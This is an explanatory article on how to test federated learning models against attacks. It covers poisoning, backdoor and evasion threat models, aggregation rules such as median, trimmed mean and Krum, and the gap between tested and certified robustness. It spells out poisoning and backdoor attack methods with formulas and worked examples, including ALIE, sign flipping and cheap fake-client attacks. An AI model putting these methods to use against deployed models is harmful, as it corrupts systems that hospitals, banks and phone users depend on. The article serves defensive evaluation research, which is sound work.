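# Testing federated models against attacks: why the tests cannot cover every attack, and what certificates can replace

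## Federated learning, its attackers and two kinds of evidence about robustness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses, including Google's next-word prediction, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, and joint projects by hospitals on medical records and by banks on fraud. The usual motive,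 as the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) explained in a 2025 briefing, is that some data are too sensitive or too tightly regulated to gather in one place.

Anyone who controls a client can influence the model, and the server knows little about what its clients do. A federated model is robust to the extent that it keeps working when some clients, or some of the people who later give it inputs, try to make it fail. Evidence about robustness comes in two kinds. An evaluator can attack the model and measure the damage, or prove that no attack of a given kind can do more than a given amount of damage.

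### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the typical process that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe, the server first picks a set of clients $S_t$ from those available (a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi). It sends them the current parameters $w_t$ and a training program. Client $k$ trains on its $n_k$ local examples and arrives at its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average of the results, and that average becomes the shared model for the next round:

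$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k,\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k .$$

If we define client $k$'s update as $\Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$, the same rule becomes $w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The formula does not limit the size of $\Delta_k$, so one client can shift the average a long way by sending an enormous update. Many defences therefore replace the mean with another aggregation rule (the function that combines the updates), such as the median.

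McMahan and colleagues compared two federated learning algorithms, FedSGD and FedAvg. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient over all its local data, and the whole federation takes one gradient step per round. In FedAvg, each client makes $E$ passes over its $n_k$ local examples in batches of size $B$, taking $En_k/B$ steps before it reports. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes therefore takes 240 local steps per round, compared with FedSGD's one. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which $E=1$ and the whole local dataset is one batch. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds, which matters because uploading from a phone is slow, while the extra local computation is relatively fast.

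Averaging separately trained neural networks is not guaranteed to work in general. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was bad if the networks had started from different random parameters, but better than either network if they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$. Even so, honest clients' updates spread out when their data differ in distribution. This matters when judging a defence, because many defences work by detecting updates that differ from the rest. Avent and colleagues list heterogeneous data among the things that violate the assumptions behind robust aggregation.

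### Who takes part, and what the server can see

Federations are broadly either cross-device, made up of phones and other small devices, or cross-silo, made up of organisations. The figures below follow Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all |
| Rounds a given client joins | probably one at most | possibly every round |
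| Server can address a client individually | no | yes |

An attacker who controls a single client may be insignificant in the left-hand column but very dangerous in the right-hand one. An evaluator can therefore learn little about a keyboard model from a test on a simulated federation of 20 hospitals, or vice versa.

The server cannot check the training data for signs of tampering in either type, because federated learning is meant to keep the data out of its reach. Often it cannot examine individual updates either. Google's earlier system for its Gboard keyboard used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the combined update of many clients without revealing any individual update. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training examples instead. Protected server hardware decrypts the examples and runs only programs that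 Google has published in advance, and the operator still cannot read the examples. Avent and colleagues point out that many defences against tampering need to examine the training data or a clean sample that resembles it, and a federation may offer neither.

### Three families of attack

Two of the families work by poisoning, which means corrupting the training. An attacker can poison the data on a client and let the client train honestly on it (data poisoning), or write the update directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning is at least as strong, since the attacker can send any update that the bad data would have produced. In the newer Gboard system, someone who controls a phone can falsify its examples but not an update, because the phone doesn't send one.

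In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. Researchers also call such attacks Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may output anything. Malicious clients that can see the model or the honest updates can disguise an update that pushes the model in a harmful direction by matching the usual size and spread of an honest one. The natural measure of the attack's success is the drop in accuracy on ordinary test data.

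In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the model err on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest, so that nobody notices. In Avent and colleagues' example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, and the model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model classifies all green cars as birds. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for detecting backdoors, so evaluators instead report the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The distinction between backdoors and untargeted poisoning is blurry, because a backdoor triggered by a feature that happens to be in every test picture has the same effect as an untargeted attack.

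Evasion attacks target the finished model rather than its training. The attacker alters an input slightly, often by less than a person would notice, until the model gets it wrong. Models trained in other ways face this threat too, but in federated learning the server sends the model to clients during training, so a malicious client may be able to study the parameters and use them to compute the alteration. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) cites earlier work by Zizzo and colleagues, who reduced the accuracy of undefended, then state-of-the-art federated models to 0%.

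Attackers may also try to extract clients' private data from the updates or the model. NIST, the US standards institute, lists privacy attacks alongside evasion and poisoning, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), treats information-stealing as a threat to robustness too. Privacy attacks have to be measured differently, by what the attacker learns, because a model can leak a great deal of data without losing any accuracy.

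### A ceiling and a floor

*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines empirical robustness as a model's performance against a set of known attacks, and certified robustness as robustness proved under stated attack conditions.

Fix the training procedure (with its defence), the test data and the threat model, which is the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For each attack $a$ in $A$, let $\mathrm{acc}(a)$ be the accuracy that remains when the attacker carries it out. The quantity of interest is the worst case,

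$$R(A)=\min_{a\in A}\mathrm{acc}(a).$$

(If $A$ is infinite, read "greatest lower bound" for "minimum".) An evaluator runs some subset $T$ of these attacks and reports $R(T)$, the lowest accuracy seen. That is the model's empirical robustness. A certificate is a number $L$ together with a proof that $\mathrm{acc}(a)\ge L$ for every $a$ in $A$, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Since leaving attacks out of a minimum can only raise it or leave it unchanged,

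$$L\;\le\;R(A)\;\le\;R(T).$$

The test result is a ceiling on the worst-case accuracy and the certificate is a floor.

Suppose a threat model allows exactly three attacks. The model keeps 88% accuracy under the first, 81% under the second and 63% under the third, so the true worst case is 63%. An evaluator who runs only the first two attacks reports a worst case of 81%, which is correct for those two but 18 points above the true worst case. Suppose there is also a proof that accuracy cannot fall below 55% under any of the three. Together, the two figures show that the true worst case is between 55% and 81%. If the evaluator runs the third attack, the range shrinks to between 55% and 63%. The remaining 8-point gap exists because the proven bound is loose, so further testing cannot close it. Under a realistic threat model, the true worst case is unknown.

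This relation is standard in research on evasion. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses it as a sanity check. Under AutoAttack, a strong and widely used evasion attack, measured accuracy stayed above certified accuracy at every attack size tried. A lower figure would have meant a mistake in the proof, the code or the set-up. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) applies the relation by counting inputs. If an attack succeeds on 30% of the inputs, at most 70% can be robust, and at least the share that a verifier has proved robust must be. The argument requires only a set of allowed attacks and a part of that set, so it also holds when each $a$ is a way of corrupting the training.

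Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed attack. For poisoning, it is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case accuracy, but it can be well below it even when the proof for each input is as tight as possible. This is because a poisoner has to choose one attack on the training, and that attack then applies to all the inputs. Suppose there are two test inputs and two possible attacks, one of which makes the model misclassify only the first input and the other only the second. The worst-case accuracy is 50%, but the certified accuracy is zero because neither input is safe from both attacks.

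The bounds are reversed for quantities that the attacker wants to raise, such as the attack success rate. The highest rate seen in tests is a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate has to provide the upper bound.

All of this assumes that both numbers concern the same model, metric and threat model. If the 55% certificate allows for one malicious client out of twenty and the tests used four, a measured accuracy of 40% would not contradict the certificate, and the two figures would not bound the same quantity. If the certificate covers only accuracy on ordinary inputs, a backdoored model can satisfy it and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears. The models can also differ, because some certified methods add noise to the parameters or take a vote among several models, and the proof then covers only the noisy or voting version. Both figures usually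 have sampling error, so a small violation of the inequality may be due to chance.

### A tool that left the tests out

In *FederatedTrust*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) had to choose between the two kinds of evidence when they built a tool that gives a federated model a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is the average over six "pillars": privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation (how the system manages its clients and models). Their taxonomy has more than 30 metrics, three of which concern resistance to attack. The first is whether the system has a defence against poisoning. The second is empirical robustness, which they propose to measure by mounting a poisoning attack. In their worked derivation, one client overwrites the shared model with a backdoored one. The third is certified robustness, which they define as the smallest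 perturbation that changes the model's prediction and compute with a score called CLEVER.

The prototype includes only the third. They dropped the check for a poisoning defence because FederatedScope, the framework they built on, does not record whether one is in use, and they added that certified robustness against poisoning would be another way to verify it. They dropped empirical robustness because it depends on each attack type and "the number of possibilities and complexity is huge". Certified robustness, they wrote, "could help to cover this metric". The prototype's other robustness metrics are test accuracy, the use of personalisation and the number of clients, so the score measures resistance to attack only through certified robustness, a single number that the server computes after training.

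The choice is understandable in what they call a lightweight prototype, and the wording is cautious. A follow-up from the same group, *Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023), still takes the clients' CLEVER scores as an input. It also assumes that clients report their statistics truthfully and do not interfere with the protocol, which is odd because a robustness score is supposed to anticipate attacks by those same clients.

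They argue that there are too many attacks for testing to cover and that a certificate can make up for the missing tests. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. A certificate might exist only for a different threat model, which is a concern here because the metric they left out concerned poisoned training, while the one they kept concerns altered inputs. Or the certificate might cover the right attacks but guarantee an accuracy of only 3%, which would be valid but useless.

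A huge number of possible attacks does not by itself make testing inadequate, because $R(A)$ depends only on the worst attack, and an evaluator who could reliably find that one could ignore the rest. *SoK* (2020), a review of certified robustness for neural networks, makes the same point about evasion, where an attack that finds a damaging input whenever one exists amounts to a complete verification.

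## Deciding which attacker to test against

The worst case $R(A)$ depends on which attacks the evaluator includes in $A$. The evaluator may reject a system that is safe in practice if $A$ includes attacks that nobody could carry out, or approve an unsafe one if $A$ leaves out feasible attacks. Before testing, the evaluator therefore has to decide what the attacker wants and knows, what they can corrupt, how many clients they control and how often those clients take part. Researchers have argued about these choices since *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) claimed that most published attacks assumed an attacker who could not exist in production.

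### What the attacker wants

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They argued that these harm every user and can go unnoticed for a long time, because the operator has no benchmark for the model's accuracy. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy but an attack holds it to 80%, the operator may believe that 80% is the best it can do.

An attacker needs less power to plant a backdoor than to mount an untargeted attack. The same paper notes, in its review of earlier work, that mislabelled data can put a backdoor into a federation with state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted attacks using mislabelled data have no effect even on an undefended one. A good result against untargeted attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to backdoors, and an evaluator who cares about both has to test both.

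### What the attacker knows

Most evaluators assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. They usually justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The assumption is also realistic, because an attacker who guesses plain averaging will often be right. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, all of which support plain averaging, while only three list a robust rule.

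Researchers disagree more about whether to assume the attacker knows the honest updates. In the strong setting, the attacker sees every honest client's update before writing their own. Chen and colleagues call this impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the upload deadline. They instead let malicious clients see only each other's updates.

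Whether a defence passes a test can depend on which attacker the evaluator chooses. Shejwalkar's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), tested his own defence, Divide-and-Conquer, with 20% malicious clients on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The defence failed against attackers who knew the honest clients' updates but held against attackers who didn't.

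The attacker may also know the current global model. Anyone who controls a sampled client's device can read the model there, but someone who only feeds the device bad data can't. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that querying the model a phone uses for predictions doesn't help, because it is not the one in training. Not knowing the model can weaken an attack. One of their data-poisoning attacks, which uses a stand-in model to choose false labels, was less effective when the stand-in had the wrong architecture.

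### Data or updates

Model poisoning gives an attacker more power than data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the gradient of $\max(x,y)$, which is always 0 or 1 with respect to either input. An attacker who writes the update can put a gradient of 50 at that point in the network, which no training data can produce.

The argument for testing data poisoning as well is that more people can do it. A model poisoner has to break into a device and keep control of it, while a data poisoner only has to influence what the device trains on. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limits at about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. They also cap a malicious client's dataset at 100 times the average size, because phones can process only a limited amount of data in a round.

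They then combined three yes-or-no choices: whether the attacker can write updates or only data, whether it sees the global model, and whether it adapts during training or prepares everything beforehand. This gives eight threat models, and they kept two.

- Two combine model poisoning with no sight of the model, which is contradictory, because control of the device brings sight of the model.
- Three give the attacker sight of the model but have them poison only data, or prepare everything beforehand. An attacker with that much access would do better to write updates and adapt them.
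- One has a data poisoner adapt to a model they can't see.

That leaves two attackers to test against: a data poisoner who prepares everything in advance without seeing the model, and a model poisoner who sees the model and adapts every round. This reasoning assumes that clients send updates. In the newer Gboard system they don't, so only the data poisoner is left.

### How many clients, and how often they take part

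Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically gave the attacker 20 to 25% of all clients, and some papers claimed their defences could withstand 50%. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a federation simulated from the users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The federation has over 300,000 clients, so an attacker with the usual 20% would control about 60,000 devices.

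In a large federation, the attacker also has to wait until the server samples their clients. Many attack papers instead assume the attacker takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues object to this with two calculations, both of which need some correction. The calculations are for a federation of 100 clients, from which the server picks 10 at random each round.

Suppose that an attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round, and that the attacker wants to be 99% sure of getting them. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients. This is right if the server draws with replacement, so that it can pick the same client twice. If a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, the number $X$ of malicious picks then satisfies

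$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k},$$

which first passes 99% at $p=0.71$. If the server draws ten different clients, the answer is 69. The correction is small, but the requirement is extreme, since an attacker rarely needs near-certainty in any given round. With only 10 malicious clients, four or more appear together in about 0.8% of rounds, or some 16 times in 2,000 rounds.

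The other calculation misleads more. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, "almost impossible". But that is the chance that the server picks one named client in five given rounds in a row. An attacker with ten clients doesn't care which of them gets in. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 67\%$$

per round, and $0.67^5$ is about 13%. The attacker can also wait for a lucky streak. The first run of five such rounds comes after about 20 rounds on average, and Chen and colleagues train for 500 to 2,000.

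The same arithmetic shows how differently sampling affects different tests:

| Federation | Sampled per round | Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 clients (Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST) | 50 | 3 (about 0.01%) | 0.4% |
| 34,000 clients (the same) | 50 | 34 (0.1%) | 5% |
| 100 clients (Chen and colleagues) | 10 | 1 (1%) | 10% |
| 100 clients (the same) | 10 | 10 (10%) | 67% |
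| 342,477 clients (Khan and colleagues) | 50 | about 13,700 (4%) | 87% |
| 20 hospitals | 20 | 1 (5%) | 100% |

Random sampling protects the federation in the first row very well but does not protect the hospitals. The federation that Chen and colleagues simulate is as small as a cross-silo federation, but the server samples its clients as it would in a cross-device one, so it fits neither of the usual types.

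### What a malicious client costs

The argument for the low percentages is economic. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their operating-system protections. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or hijack a popular app. Either way, the attacker may need a team of engineers to keep up with changes in the target app, and those engineers could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An app insider might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too, which the usual threat model excludes.

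Fake clients are far cheaper than compromised ones because one computer can emulate many phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app and real data on it. Under these simple assumptions, a compromised client costs $100 and a fake one costs $1.

They simulated 1,000 clients learning to classify CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the median as the aggregation rule. When 20% of clients were malicious, 251 fake clients costing $251 reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Two hundred compromised clients, costing $20,000, reduced it to 10.6%, about the same as random guessing.

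The most worrying result came from an attacker who combined one compromised real client with 249 fake ones. The attacker trained an image generator on the real client's photographs, then used the synthetic images to imitate honest clients and tune the malicious updates against them. The attack cost $250 and reduced accuracy to 13.3%, even though the real client had no photographs from three of the ten classes. An attacker who cannot see honest updates is therefore less restricted than they seem, because they may be able to produce good substitutes.

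The prices are assumptions, and even at a low price per client, a large share of a big federation can be expensive. An attacker would need over 100 million fake clients to make up ten per cent of a federation with a billion honest phones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection against mass fakes, and see the danger in federations that run on third-party software, social-media accounts, or devices such as cameras and routers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions an obstacle that is fairly easy to impose, a limit on how many new clients may join per round. An evaluator should check whether the deployment has such a limit before ruling out fake clients.

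### Tests under production conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their attacks on simulated cross-device federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 sampled per round. They also designed stronger attacks than those in the literature. Their headline figures for the plain mean, with no defence at all, were these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
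|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With robust aggregation rules, the loss was at most 1 point at these shares and mostly stayed below 1 point even with 1% of clients malicious. Norm-bounding, which only shrinks any update longer than a set length, did about as well as more elaborate rules. The paper concluded that production federated learning is "highly robust" with simple defences, and that even the plain mean converges with high accuracy.

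The claim about simple defences has better support than the claim about the plain mean. The paper calls a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system, and a loss of 9 or 10 points is larger than that. Its FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent. The results section gives losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, but the headline figures imply 10 and 2. The meaning of the 0.01% column is unclear for CIFAR10, because 0.01% of the 1,000 clients in that simulation is a tenth of a client.

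How they scored attacks matters more. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. But they also report that, under the plain mean, a single sampled model poisoner stops all further learning, because nothing limits the size of its update. The score may then reflect how far training got before the first malicious client was sampled. That is informative if the operator checks every round on clean data and keeps the best model, but an operator who deploys the last round's model could get much lower accuracy.

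Khan and colleagues tested at a larger scale, training a next-word predictor on the Stack Overflow data for 1,500 rounds with 50 clients in each. Their attack pushes against the average honest update. It did serious damage with 20% malicious clients, but below 5% it had no effect on the plain mean. The attack was probably too weak when diluted among so many honest updates. Rare sampling can't explain the result, because with 4% malicious clients about 87% of rounds include at least one. The plain mean still sets no limit on how far one client can move the average, so the result does not show that it would survive a different attack.

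Chen and colleagues studied backdoor attacks using their framework, TFLlib, which covers six datasets of images, text and tables. They trained with FedAvg and no defence, made between 1% and 10% of clients malicious, and let random sampling determine whether those clients took part in a round. In the "ideal" condition, clients had similar data and equally good devices and connections, except that FEMNIST kept its natural split by writer. In the "practical" condition, data, devices and connections all varied between clients.

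They also changed what counts as success. Attack papers usually report the attack success rate in the final round, which can be a lucky one. Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of the rounds. If $W$ is that set of rounds and $\mathrm{asr}_t$ the success rate in round $t$, they compute

$$\mathrm{BSA}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\mathrm{asr}_t,\qquad \mathrm{BSV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}(\mathrm{asr}_t-\mathrm{BSA})^2}.$$

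They call BSV a variance, but it is a standard deviation. A backdoor whose success rate alternates between 10% and 90%, ending on 90%, has a BSA of 50% and a BSV of 40 points. To measure the loss of utility, they report the mean and spread of ordinary accuracy over the same rounds. They also define a matching pair of measures for untargeted attacks, based on the loss of accuracy, but have published only the backdoor results.

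Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical ones the results diverged:

- On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack that uses rare, untypical inputs (EdgeCase) stayed effective. Three others did much worse at every share of malicious clients: DBA, which splits the trigger among several clients, Neurotoxin, which is designed to make backdoors last, and Replace, which scales up the malicious update until it dominates the average.
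- On Purchase100, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Replace hardly worked.
- On CIFAR10 and two text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often.

This is good evidence that idealised tests can overstate the danger of particular backdoors, but it doesn't show that backdoors are a minor problem. The two conditions, as Chen and colleagues define them, differ only in how varied the clients are, so comparing them can't show how much random sampling contributes. Their practical threat model also forbids scaling up updates, which is how Replace works, so this restriction may partly explain why Replace is weak. An unstable backdoor can still be harmful. If the operator releases a model from a random late round, BSA is roughly the chance that the trigger works on it, so even a BSA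 of 50% would be a serious risk.

Realistic conditions can also help the attacker. In tests on pictures of clothing, Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. As they made the clients' data more varied, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59%, while accuracy without an attack barely changed.

### Where a realistic attacker is too weak a test

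Small federations are the clearest exception to the case for realism. One malicious hospital out of 20 is 5% of the clients, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a model poisoner, and the hospital takes part in every round. As early as 2018, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* used a federation of 10 honest clients and one or two fake ones to make the point that, when every client has equal influence, enough fake clients can outweigh any number of honest ones.

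Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, so model poisoning would require either an attacker to break into a large organisation and stay undetected, or organisations to risk breaking the contract. They therefore tested cross-silo federations only against poisoned data from the organisations' customers or patients, and found no effect even on the plain mean. Oddly, this leaves out the case in which an organisation is itself the attacker, although their introduction gives competing banks as an example of clients that do not trust each other. A contract makes an attack less likely, but an evaluator usually wants to know what happens if one occurs anyway.

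Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, answered the economic argument. Their attacker controls only fake clients and knows only the global models that the server sends them. With 10% fake clients, the accuracy of a model trained on the Purchase data fell by 32%, even though the server used the trimmed mean, set to allow for the correct number of fakes.

They also object that robustness concerns the worst case. A single compromised client can do great damage if the server samples it near the end of training. With three malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 sampled per round, the chance that one appears in the last ten rounds is about 4%. An operator might accept that risk but should know about it, and an average over a few simulated runs will probably hide it. Testers can simulate the late selection deliberately and report the result alongside its probability.

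The measured effect may also be small because the attack is poorly designed. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found that earlier attacks push the model in different directions in different rounds, so their effects partly cancel out. The lowest accuracy measured under production conditions is only $R(T)$ in the earlier inequality, and a better attack under the same conditions could push accuracy below it.

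The strongest reason to test beyond the realistic setting is that tests with a weak attacker can't distinguish between defences. With 0.1% of clients malicious, data poisoning lowered the undefended Purchase model's accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so a defence that did nothing would have passed the test. An evaluator can avoid this by starting from the deployment's real sampling scheme and raising the number of malicious clients until the plain mean fails. The evaluator should then test the defence across that whole range, both with and without letting the attacker see honest updates. Results at the low end estimate present risk, and results at the high end show whether the defence has any effect.

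## Testing with attacks that lower overall accuracy

To test a federation against an untargeted attack, an evaluator proceeds in four steps:

1. Train the model with no attacker, using the aggregation rule under test, and record its accuracy.
2. Choose the share of clients that are malicious.
3. Train again from the same initial parameters. Whenever a malicious client takes part in a round, replace its update with the one the attack prescribes.
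4. Subtract the accuracy under attack from the clean accuracy.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, for example, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, had every client take part in every round, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

The clean run needs the same aggregation rule as the attacked run, because a robust rule can lower accuracy by itself. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit recogniser on 20 honest clients with differing data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. With no attacker present, the plain mean reached 98.8% accuracy and the median 80.4%. An evaluator who compared an attacked median with a clean mean would blame the attacker for an 18-point loss that the median causes. It is best to report clean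 accuracy under both rules, because an evaluator who never ran the mean would not notice the loss.

Papers also differ in how they count malicious clients and which rounds they score. "20% malicious" usually means that the attacker has taken over a fifth of the clients, but in tests with fake clients it can mean that the attacker adds one fake for every five genuine clients, which is 16.7% of the total. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) averages accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, while *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) scores the model from the best round, as do the production tests described earlier.

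### The aggregation rules

Suppose $n$ clients report in a round and $f$ of them are malicious. Client $i$ sends the update $\Delta_i$, a vector with one coordinate per model parameter. If all clients have equal weight, FedAvg's weighted average is the plain mean, $\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i$.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate $j$ separately. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ are the clients' values for that coordinate in order of size, the median is the middle value (or the average of the middle two), and the trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ lowest and $\beta$ highest:

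$$\mathrm{TrimmedMean}_j=\frac{1}{n-2\beta}\sum_{i=\beta+1}^{n-\beta}x_{(i)} .$$

Krum looks at whole vectors and keeps just one of them. Let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. Krum returns the update with the nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{Krum}=\Delta_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Multi-Krum picks several updates in this way and averages them. It usually works better than Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a form of trimmed mean.

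Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of $f$, the number of malicious clients. Fang and colleagues gave the server the true number, which favours the defence because a real server has to guess it.

Theorists usually define robustness by how far the output can stray from the honest average $\bar\Delta$. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, a robust rule guarantees

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathrm{output}-\bar\Delta\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2,$$

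where $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and $c$ is a constant. They also show that no rule can achieve an error of smaller order. So the attacker always has some room, and the room grows as honest clients disagree more. The better attacks differ mainly in how they use it.

### Ten clients, one coordinate

Suppose eight honest clients send these values for one coordinate: −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean, median and trimmed mean are all 0.2. Two malicious clients want to lower the result. In a crude attack they both send −100, and in a subtle one they both send −0.1, which is higher than two of the honest values.

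| Rule | Honest clients only | Crude attack | Subtle attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −19.84 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=2$ | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The crude attack badly distorts the mean but has only a small effect on the other two rules. The ranking reverses under the subtle attack, and the mean does best. The mean averages two slightly wrong values with eight from honest clients, which limits their effect, while the other rules discard high values from honest clients to compensate for low values that were never extreme.

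The trimmed mean also depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, trimming removes only one of the two values of −100, and the result is −12.4.

### Three simple attacks

In label flipping, a malicious client trains normally on wrong labels. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, the attacker replaces label $l$ with $L-1-l$, so with ten digits, a picture of a 0 is labeled 9 and a picture of a 1 is labeled 8. The attacker needs only the client's own data. The attack tests whether an aggregation rule can tolerate clients that follow the protocol but have bad data.

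Robust rules can often withstand label flipping, but not always. In Fang and colleagues' tests on pictures of tissue from cancer patients, label flipping raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 17% to 37% but left it unchanged under the median. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) suggest why the attack tends to be weak: its updates probably fall on both sides of the honest ones, whereas an effective attacker puts every malicious value on the harmful side.

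Gaussian noise is an even simpler attack. The attacker draws each update at random, $\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$, and needs to know nothing. Large noise shows whether a rule lets extreme values through, but noise of ordinary size mostly averages out. When Fang and colleagues fitted the noise distribution to the honest clients' parameters, most of the error rates they measured hardly changed.

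Sign flipping at least has a direction. The attacker computes the client's honest update and sends $\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}=-\lambda\Delta_i$ with $\lambda>0$, which again requires only the client's own data. If all honest updates equalled $\Delta$, the mean would be

$$\frac{(n-f)-\lambda f}{n}\,\Delta .$$

With 20% malicious clients and $\lambda=1$, the mean update is $0.6\,\Delta$, so training slows down. It reverses only when $\lambda$ exceeds 4. An evaluator who tries only $\lambda=1$ could easily conclude that the plain mean is robust.

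### Small shifts and reversed directions

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, challenged the assumption that an attacker has to send something extreme. Their attack, ALIE, shifts every coordinate by a modest number of standard deviations:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{mal}}_j=\mu_j-z\,\sigma_j .$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attacker can estimate both from the malicious clients' data, if those clients are representative, and does not need to know the aggregation rule. The shift can also go upwards.

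The attacker chooses $z$ so as to capture the median. Take 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs 16 honest clients whose values lie even further out than the malicious value. That leaves 24 of the 40 honest clients on the near side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, then

$$\Phi(z)=\frac{50-26}{40}=0.6,\qquad z\approx0.25 .$$

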